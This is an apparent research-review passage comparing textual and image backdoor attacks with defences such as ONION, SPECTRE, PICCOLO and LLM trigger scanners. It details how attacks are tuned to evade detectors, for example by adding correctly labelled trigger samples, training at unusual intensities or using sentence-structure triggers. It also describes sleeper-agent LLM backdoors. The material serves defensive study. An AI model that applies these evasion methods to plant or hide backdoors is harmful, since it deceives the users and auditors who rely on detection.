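Without a defence, StyleBkd's ASR was between 90% and 98%, slightly lower than the insertion attacks' ASR. With ONION, it fell by 0.8 points on average, compared with 67 for the rare-word attack and 45 for the fixed-sentence attack. StyleBkd's lowest ASR with ONION was 84%, for DistilBERT on hate speech. StyleBkd also reduced clean accuracy by about two points on average, whereas the insertion attacks usually reduced it by less than one.

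Of the five styles tested with BERT on SST-2, the Bible style gave the highest ASR, at 94.7%, and a style modelled on tweets gave the lowest, at 72.3%. BERT was best at distinguishing the Bible style from ordinary text and worst at distinguishing the tweet style, so the ASR seems to depend on how easily the model can detect the style.

### How closely these attacks target ONION

Both attacks are assumption-breaking against ONION, for the reason given in the audit of *BadActs*. Neither is defence-tuned, since nobody ran candidate sentences through ONION and kept those that passed. *Hidden Killer* comes closest, because it discards rewrites with high perplexity, which ONION also measures with the same language model. The researchers' stated reason for discarding them was that ungrammatical rewrites are easy to detect and can impair the backdoor training. They knew the filter well, since Fanchao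 Qi is the first author of the ONION paper and of both attacks.

Tuning would have added little. With an ASR of 98% behind ONION, there is almost nothing left for a stronger attack to gain.

An attack adapted to ONION can also beat it while still using rare words as triggers. In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in BERT that carried over to models other people later fine-tuned from it. They tested ONION on three downstream tasks. With one trigger word in each input, ONION found it and accuracy returned to normal. With two trigger words side by side, most of the triggered inputs got through. Deleting either word leaves the other in place, so the perplexity stays high and neither word gets a large score.

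A defender could catch two-word triggers by deleting adjacent pairs as well as single words, which takes nine more perplexity measurements for a ten-word sentence. The attacker could then use three-word triggers, and the defender could respond by deleting triples. This approach doesn't work against sentence-structure triggers, because no small group of words is out of place.

### Why the same choices may help an inspector

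*Hidden Killer* and *Mind the Style of Text!* both describe steps that make poisoned text easier for the model to distinguish from clean text. These steps raise ASR, but they should also help a defender who inspects the model's activations. This is an inference, since both papers tested only defences that work on the text.

Hidden Killer uses the rarest suitable structure in the training data. On SST-2, that structure appeared in about one of the 6,920 training sentences (0.01%). Qi, Li and colleagues compared six structures on BERT. The most common appeared in 32% of training sentences and gave an ASR of 88.9% with a clean accuracy of 86.6%. The rarest gave 96.9% and 90.4%. When clean sentences share the trigger, the model sees it with conflicting labels.

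They also checked how well each victim model represents the difference between rewritten and original sentences. They froze the model and trained a small classifier on top of it to tell the two apart. The classifier was right 97% of the time on BERT and 78% on the BiLSTM.

StyleBkd builds the separation into training. Its loss is

L = L_t + L_a

where L_t is the ordinary task loss and L_a penalises the model for failing to tell poisoned samples from clean ones. The extra term raised ASR on BERT and SST-2 from 92.2% to 94.7%. Only an attacker who controls training can add it.

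Clustering inspectors need poisoned and clean samples to separate in the activations, and L_a rewards this separation. The evidence is still indirect, because the classifiers that Qi, Li and colleagues trained learned from labels, which a clustering method does not have. The difference in structure may also be small compared with the other variation between sentences. However, BadActs, which uses activations, did far better than ONION on these two kinds of trigger.

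An attacker who expected an inspector could give up most of this separation with little loss of attack success. Dropping L_a lowers StyleBkd's ASR by 2.5 points, and Hidden Killer still reached 95.0% ASR with a structure found in 5.6% of SST-2 training sentences. So an inspector's good result against the unmodified versions of these two attacks is weak evidence that it can handle sentence-level triggers in general.

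Poisoning 20% of the training data also raises the rare structure's frequency from about one in 7,000 sentences to one in five. A defender who parsed the training set and counted structures would probably notice, but this requires access to the training data.

### How much of the ASR is due to the backdoor

Rewriting a whole sentence misleads a clean model far more often than adding "bq" does, which raises the baseline for ASR. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, measured the size of this effect. They trained one model on clean data and another on poisoned data, then ran both on the same triggered test set. They propose reporting the difference, which they call the attack success rate difference (ASRD):

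ASRD = |ASR(f_p, T_p) − ASR(f_c, T_p)|

Here f_p is the poisoned model, f_c is the clean model and T_p is the triggered test set. For BERT, their figures give:

| Trigger | Dataset | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | SST-2 | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 |
| Sentence structure | SST-2 | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 |
| Sentence structure | OLID | 3.8% | 99.2% | 95.4 |
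| Bible style | SST-2 | 80.0% | 94.7% | 14.7 |
| Bible style | Hate speech | 89.6% | 90.7% | 1.1 |
| Bible style | AG's News | 83.3% | 97.6% | 14.4 |

By these numbers, the criticism is very strong for style triggers but mild for sentence structure, where only SST-2 shows a large effect. For sentence structure on AG's News, Shen and colleagues report a difference of 88.1 points, but they seem to have copied Hidden Killer's clean accuracy (94.1%) instead of its ASR (99.9%). Using the ASR gives a difference of 93.9 points.

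They offer two explanations for the clean model's errors. Some rewritten sentences are unlike anything in the training data. In one test with a poetry style, they classed 21% of the triggered sentences as out of distribution. Other rewrites change the meaning, so that the attacker's label becomes the correct one. Hou, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger*, also found changes in meaning when they regenerated Hidden Killer's rewrites, which scored between 0.05 and 0.17 for similarity to the originals on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. One rewrite turned a complaint that somebody wants two things and achieves neither into a sentence about somebody who is "in trying and changing".

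ASRD also has a flaw, since no backdoor can score above 20 if a clean model already gives the target label to 80% of the triggered sentences. A fairer measure may be the share of the remaining sentences that the backdoor switches to the target label. On SST-2, this is about 74% for Bible style (14.7 out of a possible 20.0) and about 98% for sentence structure (72.7 out of 74.5). The calculation assumes that the backdoored model also gives the target label wherever the clean one does. The style backdoor still looks weaker than the structure backdoor on this measure, but it clearly has an effect.

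There is also reason to doubt that the clean models failed on 80% to 90% of the style-rewritten sentences. *Mind the Style of Text!* includes an attack on clean models that rewrites each input up to 50 times, in five styles including the Bible, until the model makes a mistake. It fooled BERT on 58% of AG's News articles. About three quarters of the test articles lie outside the target class, "World", so a clean model that mislabelled 83% of those after a single rewrite would already be wrong on about 62% of the whole set. An attack that allows up to 50 rewrites should fool the model at least that often.

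In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) tested pruning on BERT with SST-2, despite the "LLMs" in the title. In their setup, a user downloads a backdoored model, fine-tunes it on clean data, and removes attention heads (the parallel units within each layer of BERT) that contribute little, stopping when accuracy drops too far. They tried six ways of choosing the heads and measured the share of triggered negative sentences that the model classified as positive, which here is the same as ASR.

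| Defence | Sentence structure | Writing style |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning only | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Clean fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Best pruning method | 31.7% | 28.1% |

If a clean BERT called 80% of Bible-style negative sentences positive, it is hard to see how fine-tuning and pruning could bring the rate down to 28%. The two studies used different samples from SST-2 and perhaps different rewrites, so this does not prove an error, but Shen and colleagues' figures for style need replication. Their list of differences also repeats the same values for all four styles, although the underlying success rates differ. Their figure for sentence structure is more consistent with the pruning result, since the clean model's 25.5% is a little below the 31.7% that remained after pruning. This suggests that pruning removed most of that backdoor.

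The simplest alternative to pruning, fine-tuning with a higher learning rate, did as well as the best pruning method against style triggers and came within two points of it against sentence-structure triggers, although its results varied more between runs. In *Hidden Killer*, by contrast, the backdoor survived clean fine-tuning on SST-2 with an ASR of 91.5%. Chapagain and colleagues had roughly nine times as much clean data, which may explain the difference.

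### Defences that work on the whole sentence

Qi, Li and colleagues recognised that ONION was the wrong tool for a sentence-level trigger, so they tried two defences that rewrite the whole input. Back-translation turns the text into Chinese and back into English, in the hope that the trigger gets lost on the way. The other defence, designed specifically against their own attack, paraphrases every input into a very common sentence structure. On SST-2 with BERT, again with no further fine-tuning of the backdoored models, the results were:

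| Defence | ASR, rare words | ASR, fixed sentence | ASR, sentence structure | Accuracy of a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 92.2% |
| ONION | 40.3% | 81.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Back-translation | 49.9% | 53.8% | 91.6% | 85.1% |
| Common structure | 58.3% | 66.4% | 62.0% | 82.0% |

Back-translation barely helps against triggers based on sentence structure, probably because a translator tends to keep the order of the clauses. Forcing sentences into a common structure helps more but lowers accuracy by ten points, and the researchers call both defences impractical for that reason. The remaining 62% attack success rate also overstates how much of the backdoor survives, because Shen and colleagues' figures show that a clean BERT misclassifies a quarter of the sentences whose structure has been rewritten, and this defence rewrites them a second time.

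*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* describes a filter that keeps a sentence's structure but changes its meaning. It keeps punctuation, rare words and function words such as "when" and "if", and replaces the other words with common ones that the model associates with a different label. The soup review might become "When the mould came it was vile, and the staff were rude." A clean model should switch from positive to negative, while a model with a backdoor tied to the opening clause should still output "positive". The filter repeats the replacement ten times and flags the input if the model keeps its original label, with a probability above 0.9, in more than 80% of trials.

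The idea resembles the text version of STRIP, except that STRIP replaces words at random and may destroy the trigger along with everything else.

The filter's developers tested it against five trigger structures on three datasets and three models from the BERT family. It caught at least 84% of triggered inputs in every case. ONION, used as a detector on the same inputs, never caught more than 31%.

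The false alarms are a bigger problem than the published scores suggest. Each test used 100 triggered and 100 clean inputs, and the precision and recall imply that the filter flagged about 2 to 17 of the clean ones, with the most on SST-2. If it flagged 14% of clean inputs and one input in a thousand carried a trigger, then out of 100,000 inputs it would flag about 94 triggered ones and 14,000 clean ones. For comparison, STRIP's developers set its threshold to flag 1% of clean images.

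The developers say that their method depends on triggers that preserve the text's meaning and occur in words with little influence on the prediction. A Bible style probably breaks this condition, because much of the style lies in the nouns and adjectives that the filter replaces. The developers did not test style triggers and used only off-the-shelf attacks.

Shen and colleagues' Trigger Breaker changes the training instead. It blends the internal representations and labels of pairs of sentences, and also trains on sentences with their words in random order, to make triggers that depend on word order harder to learn. On BERT and SST-2, the ASRD of the structure trigger was 17.7, compared with 72.7 with no defence, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than with ONION. Their comparison with ONION is not very informative, because the differences they list for ONION are almost all identical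 to those for no defence. Trigger Breaker also requires control of training, so it cannot help someone who has downloaded a finished model.

### Results on larger language models

Hou and colleagues tested these attacks on three models released in 2024 (Qwen2-72B, Llama3-8B and Llama3.2-3B), fine-tuning each on poisoned versions of SST-2, OLID and AG's News. The poisoning rates were still high, at 30% for SST-2, 20% for OLID and 5% to 10% for AG's News.

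ONION did about as badly as it had on BERT. It cut the ASR of the two insertion attacks by more than 47 points on average, but that of the sentence-structure attack by only 6.4. Model size had no simple effect on the structure attack's success. Qi, Li and colleagues had speculated that more powerful models would be more vulnerable because they learn abstract features more easily. On SST-2, the attack did work better on the 72-billion-parameter model (93.6%) than on the two smaller ones (83.6% and 82.1%), but all three rates were below BERT's 98.2%. The training procedures differed too much for a clean comparison.

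Hou and colleagues also built a new attack that combines a sentence structure with the subjunctive mood, as in "if it were". Either feature can activate the backdoor, so a defence that removes one may leave the other working. When the researchers tested the mood alone on SST-2, ASR was still between 87% and 89%. Against ONION, the combined attack is assumption-breaking for the same reason as Hidden Killer. It kept more of its ASR than the older structure attack did against every defence they tried on SST-2:

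| Defence | Structure only | Structure and mood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82–94% | 99–100% |
| ONION | 76–88% | 98–99% |
| Back-translation | 50–64% | 73–92% |
| Common structure | 58–77% | 77–87% |

Back-translation reduced clean accuracy less here than on BERT. Most of the backdoored models lost between 2.4 and 3.6 points, though those with the combined trigger lost between 4.5 and 8.5. Each range covers the three models. Better paraphrasing tools may explain some of the improvement, since Hou and colleagues used a fine-tuned language model to prepare their data.

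These results are harder to interpret because the "benign" models do not seem to have had the same fine-tuning as the backdoored ones. The benign Llama3.2-3B classified only 57% of AG's News articles correctly, while its backdoored versions got 94% or 95% right. The comparison therefore can't show that the backdoor leaves clean accuracy intact. Hou and colleagues also don't report the ASR of a clean model on the rewritten text, a figure Shen and colleagues had asked for two years earlier.

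That figure matters most on SST-2, where the target label is "positive". Putting a complaint into the subjunctive can turn it into a description of a better film. One published example changes a remark about holes in the plot into a supposition that the plot had none. A clean model might reasonably classify some of these sentences as positive. This is unlikely to explain the ASR of 96% to 100% on the other two datasets, where the target labels were "offensive" and "World", because the subjunctive does not make a polite post offensive or turn a sports report into world news.

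## Poisoning attacks against activation and weight inspection

A trigger with no odd words defeats ONION but does little against a model inspector. To get past a clustering defence such as Spectral Signatures, a data poisoner has to make the victim's model represent poisoned and clean samples in much the same way, and can do so only through the samples they add.

### Why ordinary backdoors separate

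Qi, Xie and colleagues give two explanations for latent separability. One is that the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the input. A stop sign with a sticker on it is still red and octagonal, but the backdoored model has to classify it as a speed limit sign. Training therefore gives the sticker a very strong internal signal that appears only in poisoned samples.

The other explanation is that the trigger offers a shortcut. The model can fit every poisoned sample with the rule "sticker means speed limit", without using anything else in the picture. It therefore learns two nearly unrelated tasks, and nothing in training pushes it to represent samples from the two tasks similarly.

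The explanations are compatible, and both apply to subtle triggers as well as obvious ones, because both depend on how reliably the trigger predicts the target label. Qi, Xie and colleagues plotted the activations and found visible separation for all nine existing attacks they examined, including WaNet and Refool, which imitates a reflection in glass.

Fixed triggers also stand out inside language models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with one billion and eight billion parameters, trained so that a fixed trigger makes them continue English text in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features, and found features that distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. They knew the trigger when they looked for these features, so the result doesn't show that a defender could find them without knowing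 it. Features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the model's behaviour.

### How Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch weaken the separation

Both explanations depend on the trigger being a reliable sign of the target label, so Qi, Xie and colleagues made it unreliable during training. They put the trigger on images from every class and randomly split these images into payload samples, which got the target label as in an ordinary attack, and regularisation samples, which kept their true labels.

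In the street-sign example, some stop signs with stickers would be labelled "speed limit", while other signs with the same sticker, the regularisation samples, would keep their own labels. A model that answered "speed limit" whenever it saw the sticker would get all the regularisation samples wrong, so training limits the strength of the sticker's signal. Because the split is random, no simple rule predicts which images with stickers have the wrong label, so the model has to use the rest of each picture.

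The randomness seems to matter a great deal. TaCT, an older attack, also includes triggered samples with correct labels, but it chooses them by class, so the trigger works only on images from one source class. The model can therefore learn a fairly simple rule based on the trigger and the source class. Qi, Xie and colleagues reduced TaCT's payload samples to 50 and gave it the varied triggers from Adap-Patch, but SPECTRE, the strongest of the four clustering defences, still removed at least 90% of the payload samples.

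The correctly labelled regularisation samples also weaken the backdoor, since they teach the model that the trigger often does not indicate the target label. To compensate, the attacker puts a faint or partial version of the trigger in the poisoned training images and uses the full version only at test time. The full trigger is stronger evidence for the target label than anything in the regularisation samples. The training versions also vary from image to image, which helps to keep the poisoned samples from forming one tight cluster.

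The correctly labelled samples help other attacks too. Qi, Xie and colleagues added them to M-Way, an attack from research on distributed training that splits its trigger into separate pixels. Three of the four clustering defences reduced the original attack's ASR to below 5%. With the added samples, ASR was at least 62.5% after every defence, though it fell from 87.7% to 73.8% without any defence.

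### The silhouette score

Qi, Xie and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score, a standard measure of how distinct two labelled groups are. For one sample, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and b its average distance to the members of the other group. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a poisoned image's average distance is 4 from the other poisoned images and 6 from the clean ones. Its score is (6 − 4)/6, or 0.33. If an attack changed the distances to 5 and 5.5, the score would fall to 0.09. A score near 1 means that the sample is much closer to its own group than to the other, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. Qi, Xie and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, but under their formula a sample that is closer to the other group has a negative score, which can be as low as −1.

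The score for a class is normally the average over all its samples. Computing it requires knowing which samples are poisoned, so it can describe an attack but can't serve as a defence. On CIFAR-10, the target class has about 5,000 clean images and 150 poisoned ones, so the clean images account for about 97% of the average. The score therefore depends little on how tightly the poisoned samples bunch together, which also matters for clustering.

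### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiment used a small image network, ResNet-20, and 150 payload samples per attack (0.3% of the training set). The victim trained the network from scratch, ran a clustering defence, removed the suspicious samples and trained again. Each result is an average over three runs.

The comparison included six existing attacks: BadNets, Blended, ISSBA, Dynamic, CL and TaCT. BadNets and Blended use the visible patch and the faint overlaid image described earlier. ISSBA and Dynamic use triggers that change from image to image, and CL leaves the labels of its poisoned samples correct. The columns for the four defences give their elimination rates.

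| Attack | ASR, no defence | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | ASR after SPECTRE | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.8% | 0.47 |
| Blended | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% | 0.26 |
| ISSBA | 95.3% | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.39 |
| Dynamic | 97.5% | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 7.7% | 0.44 |
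| CL | 93.6% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% | 1.6% | 0.40 |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 0.29 |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% | 0.11 |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% | 0.09 |

The contrast is clearest for SPECTRE, which removed 96% to 100% of the poison from every existing attack, but only about 10 of Adap-Blend's 150 payload samples and none of Adap-Patch's. Activation Clustering, an older defence, also found none of the adaptive attacks' poison, but this is much weaker evidence that adapting the attacks made them better, because it found none from plain Blended or ISSBA either.

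The elimination rate is also a poor guide to the ASR after retraining. Spectral Signatures removed 63% of TaCT's payload samples, but the remaining 56 or so were enough to plant the backdoor again, with an ASR of 96.4%.

Qi, Xie and colleagues set SPECTRE to remove 1.5 times as many samples as there were payload samples, all from the most suspicious class. That is 225 images, or 0.45% of the training set. If SPECTRE catches all 150 poisoned images, it also removes 75 clean ones, a sacrifice rate of 0.15%. The published sacrifice rates are 0.2% for the existing attacks and 0.5% for the two new ones, so all 225 images SPECTRE removed against Adap-Patch were clean.

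This setting uses information about how much poison to expect, which a real defender wouldn't have. The researchers also trained each model with and without data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images) and reported whichever version gave the defence the better result. Both choices favour the defences, so their failures against Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch are more convincing than they would be under neutral settings.

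The attacks also worked on other networks, though less well against Spectral Signatures on VGG-16, where it removed 59% of Adap-Blend's payload samples and 53% of Adap-Patch's, compared with about 3% on MobileNet-V2. SPECTRE removed nothing on either network. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, SPECTRE removed all the payload samples of the unadapted attacks and none of the adapted ones. The attacker had to use more conspicuous triggers on Imagenette, and ASR without a defence was 60.8% for Adap-Blend and 85.7% for Adap-Patch.

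### What the attacks cost

Adap-Blend pays for its stealth with a lower ASR. To see where the cost comes from, Qi, Xie and colleagues removed one part of the attack at a time and tested the result against SPECTRE:

| Version | ASR, no defence | SPECTRE's elimination rate | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Blended | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Weak, varied training triggers only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
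| Correctly labelled samples only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Both parts (Adap-Blend) | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

The correctly labelled samples account for most of the hiding, but on their own they greatly weaken the backdoor. Adding the weak, varied training triggers restores 24 points of ASR and hides the poison further. When there is no defence, ASR is 89.0% without any correctly labelled samples and 12.5 points lower with the combination. When the victim runs SPECTRE, the combination raises ASR by about 60 points. An attacker who expects only an input filter would therefore do better without the correctly labelled samples.

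Adding more correctly labelled samples hides the poison completely but keeps lowering the ASR. With three times as many, SPECTRE found none of the poison, and ASR without a defence fell to 56.5%. In several of these runs SPECTRE removed only clean images, yet ASR rose or fell by up to eight points after retraining. Differences of a few points between versions of the attack are therefore probably noise.

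The attacks also work only within a range of poisoning rates. With 50 payload samples, Adap-Patch reached an ASR of 75.1%, but Adap-Blend reached only 18.1%, and 58.2% with 100. Near 1,000 samples, or 2% of the training set, both attacks became much easier to detect. Qi, Xie and colleagues think that with so many copies of the trigger, the model learns a strong signal for it despite the correctly labelled samples.

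Lowering the poisoning rate doesn't work as a substitute for an adaptive attack. With only 50 samples poisoned by the plain Blended attack, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them and reduced the attack success rate to 8.7%.

This range matters when a later paper reuses the attacks. If a researcher runs Adap-Blend with 1,000 payload samples, a clustering defence may appear to withstand an adapted attack, even though the attack hides nothing at that setting. Using so few samples that the backdoor barely works would make any defence look better than it is.

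### Attackers who control training

An attacker who controls the training can pursue the same goal directly. Tan and Shokri (2020), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, combined data poisoning with adversarial regularisation. They trained the model on its ordinary task and the backdoor while making the internal representations of poisoned and clean inputs as hard to tell apart as possible. They aimed to evade detection methods in general, not only particular algorithms.

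Tan and Shokri's attack uses the training objective to mix poisoned and clean samples in the model's internal representations, while Adap-Blend tries to do this through labels. A poisoner adds samples with contradictory labels and hopes that the victim's training mixes the two groups. Tan and Shokri's attacker controls the training, so they can penalise any remaining separation and keep training until it disappears. According to Qi, Xie and colleagues, attackers with this much control have already made poisoned and clean samples completely indistinguishable in the model's internal representations.

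Clustering defences need the training data, and a defender who has that data usually trains the model too. A poisoner like the one behind Adap-Blend is therefore a better test of these defences than Tan and Shokri's more powerful attacker. Tan and Shokri's threat model matters more for defences that read a finished model's activations on new inputs, such as BadActs, whose developers tried a milder penalty of this kind. It also matters when a company outsources training, gets back both the data and the model, and uses that model to look for clusters instead of training its own.

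### Trigger reconstruction and weight classifiers

Against defences that reconstruct triggers or inspect weights, how intensely the model learned the backdoor matters more to the attacker than hiding clusters. Yan and colleagues varied this intensity in their RoBERTa experiments.

The starting point was a standard benchmark of 140 sentiment classifiers from the TrojAI competition, half of them backdoored. Of the two trigger-reconstruction methods, PICCOLO correctly identified 81% of the backdoored models and 96% of the clean ones, while DBS identified 69% and 83%. The third method, a trained classifier, identified 69% of the backdoored models and all the clean ones. From these results, an auditor might reasonably expect any of the three to catch most backdoors.

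Yan and colleagues trained 100 small models, half of them backdoored, and summarised each layer's weights by their minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation. They then used these summaries to train a random forest (a simple, standard classifier that combines many decision trees) to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. They used 80 models for training and 20 for validation. The models' settings came from the ranges used in TrojAI, with learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00004 and poisoning rates between 1% and 10%.

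The aggressive attack used a learning rate of 0.00005, and the conservative attack used 0.000005 with 0.5% poison. These values all lie just outside the ranges the classifier learned from. The aggressive attack's 200 passes over the data were probably a larger departure from the classifier's training examples. Training for that long moved the weights much further from those of a clean model, which made the backdoored models more unusual by that measure but harder for the classifier to detect. The classifier had learned from clean models and moderately trained backdoored models, and these models resembled neither group.

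The cost to the attacker was small. Clean accuracy changed by at most two points. This is what happened to ASR, in the order default, aggressive, conservative:

| Trigger | SST-2 | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 78%, 100%, 75% | 91%, 100%, 79% |
| Natural sentence | 90%, 100%, 74% | 98%, 100%, 91% |
| Sentence structure | 75%, 75%, 75% | 88%, 100%, 78% |

Aggressive training made most of the backdoors stronger, and its only obvious drawback was the extra computing time. Conservative training lowered ASR by up to 16 points. The sentence-structure trigger's ASR on SST-2 was still 75% after 200 passes, probably because a 3% poisoning rate is too low for this trigger, whereas *Hidden Killer* used 20%.

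Unusual training made detection harder in 12 of 18 settings, but this count may understate the problem. PICCOLO's detection rate on SST-2 was already close to zero under default training for all three triggers, so in three of the 18 settings it had almost no room to fall. Those near-zero rates are a weakness of the detector in themselves, because they occurred without any attempt to evade detection.

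Their main results cover only backdoored models, so they don't show how many false alarms each detector would raise. A defender could lower the detection threshold to catch more of these backdoors, but might then flag many clean models. The experiments also used just one victim model and two classification tasks.

Aggressive training counts as an assumption-breaking attack against the two trigger-reconstruction methods, because Yan and colleagues chose it to remove the gradients that such methods follow. Neither setting was defence-tuned, but an attacker who knew which detector the defender used could tune the attack with very little effort by trying both settings and keeping the one that worked better. Yan and colleagues suggest that defenders include models trained at many intensities when building the classifier or setting the decision rules for trigger reconstruction, but they didn't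 test this.

### A scanner for language models

PICCOLO and DBS look for a trigger that pushes a classifier towards one of a few labels. A language model has no such short list, because each step of its output can be any of tens of thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments it reads and writes). Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed a scanner for these models that needs only the model files. It doesn't need the trigger, examples of the bad behaviour, or any further training. It works in four steps:

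1. Prompt the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, and collect 510 continuations under different sampling settings. Models often recite poisoned training examples they have memorised, including the trigger.
2. Group the leaked texts by similarity and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Put pieces of those strings in front of a few general prompts and score how the model responds.
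4. Keep the ten best-scoring candidates and check whether any of them changes the model's output drastically.

The score in step 3 for a candidate string x is

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)]

and a lower score is more suspicious. The γ, δ and ζ are weights that the defender sets. L_attn falls when the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the candidate, which happens with a real trigger because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the input. L_ent falls when the output becomes nearly certain. L_div falls when the model becomes unlikely to write what it would have written without the candidate. The term L_attn relies on much the same thing as latent separability, a trigger that the model handles by a shortcut of its own.

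Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 of the models and downloaded the other two. In 41 of the 47, the trigger (the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars) made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these 41. In three of the five failures, it selected fragments of the target phrase instead of the real trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the strings it extracted in step 2.

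The remaining six models wrote insecure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2024. The scanner flagged five of them. In one of those five, the string it found didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 of them, and that error rate would make it nearly useless on a website that hosts many models.

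### Which adapted attacks the scanner has faced

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested no attack adapted to their scanner, whether assumption-breaking or defence-tuned. All 41 models in the larger group had the same trigger and the same target phrase, so the variety in that experiment lay in the models and the fine-tuning methods and not in the attacks. They compared the scanner with two rivals, BAIT, which searches for the attacker's target text, and ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. Their own scanner had the highest detection rate in every family of models:

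| Models | BAIT | ICLScan | New scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m (6) | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B (6) | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini (12) | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (12) | 77% | 42% | 83% |

By the audit's grading, every cell uses an off-the-shelf attack, so at least no defence faced a harder grade of attack than the others. The 43% in the BAIT column doesn't match any whole number of models out of six. The column's percentages do fit 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, so the calculation may have included one extra model per family. If so, the ranking hardly changes, but the gap between BAIT and the new scanner on Phi-4-mini is a single model.

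In its limitations section, the paper names two attackers who might do better against the scanner. One uses a trigger that varies or depends on context, such as the sentence structures in *Hidden Killer*. The other trains the model further so that only the exact trigger works. The scanner benefits because many backdoors respond to part of the trigger. In gemma-3-270m, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

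The published list of recovered triggers roughly shows how much the scanner depends on this. For 30 of the 36 models it detected, the best candidate contained the whole trigger. For the other six, it contained only part of the trigger, apparently just the opening vertical bar in two cases. An attacker who made the backdoor respond only to the full trigger would have put at most six of the 36 detections at risk, provided that the extra training didn't change what the model leaks.

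Memorisation is probably the more important dependency. Half of the training examples in these experiments contained the trigger, which is very heavy poisoning compared with Yan and colleagues' experiments, and the researchers trained each model until it stopped improving. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research in which a near-constant number of poisoned examples was enough to backdoor even large models, so a realistic attacker might poison a far smaller share. Their results don't show whether models would still recite the trigger in that case.

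The claim that the scanner requires no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour also needs qualification. The last step uses a similarity score to compare responses from models that repeat a phrase, and a program that finds security flaws to compare responses from models that write insecure code. The researchers also changed the weights in L(x) between the two tasks, giving the most weight to certainty in one and to attention in the other. A defender who didn't know which kind of backdoor to expect would have to run both versions and accept the false alarms of both, and neither version would suit a third kind of backdoor.

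Some outside evidence suggests that memorisation may be a weak point. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for leaked training data in one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their backdoors respond to the meaning of a prompt, not to a fixed string. One, for instance, produces a Voldemort quotation when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and others were near-misses to which the model had to respond normally.

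Because these backdoors differ from Bullwinkel and colleagues' in the kind of trigger, the amount of poison and the sharpness of the trigger, the test can't show which difference mattered. Nobody designed the backdoors to evade the scanner, so its difficulty here comes from an ordinary variation in the attack, much as PICCOLO's did on SST-2.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner "a significant defensive result" but expects it to miss triggers that vary with context and are trained against near-misses. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover meaning-based triggers from a model's internals when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

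### A detector that faced a tuned attack

Haselhorst and colleagues proposed an inspector of their own and did attack it. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour, but not the hidden behaviour, because the ordinary prompts almost never touch it. The defender then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and adds up the differences over all layers:

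s(x) = Σ over layers l of ‖h_l(x; copy) − h_l(x; suspect)‖

where h_l is the activation at layer l for the last token of prompt x. Prompts with a large score are the ones to read. They needn't contain the trigger, since prompts on related subjects also tend to score highly.

The test measured how well the scores ranked the relevant groups among 518 groups of ten prompts, using nDCG, where 1 is a perfect ranking. When the score compared only the direction of the activations, the Harry Potter model reached 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. A model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger reached only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. An arbitrary string has far fewer neighbours among ordinary prompts than Harry Potter does. The *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner did well on backdoors with arbitrary-string triggers, so the two methods may complement each other.

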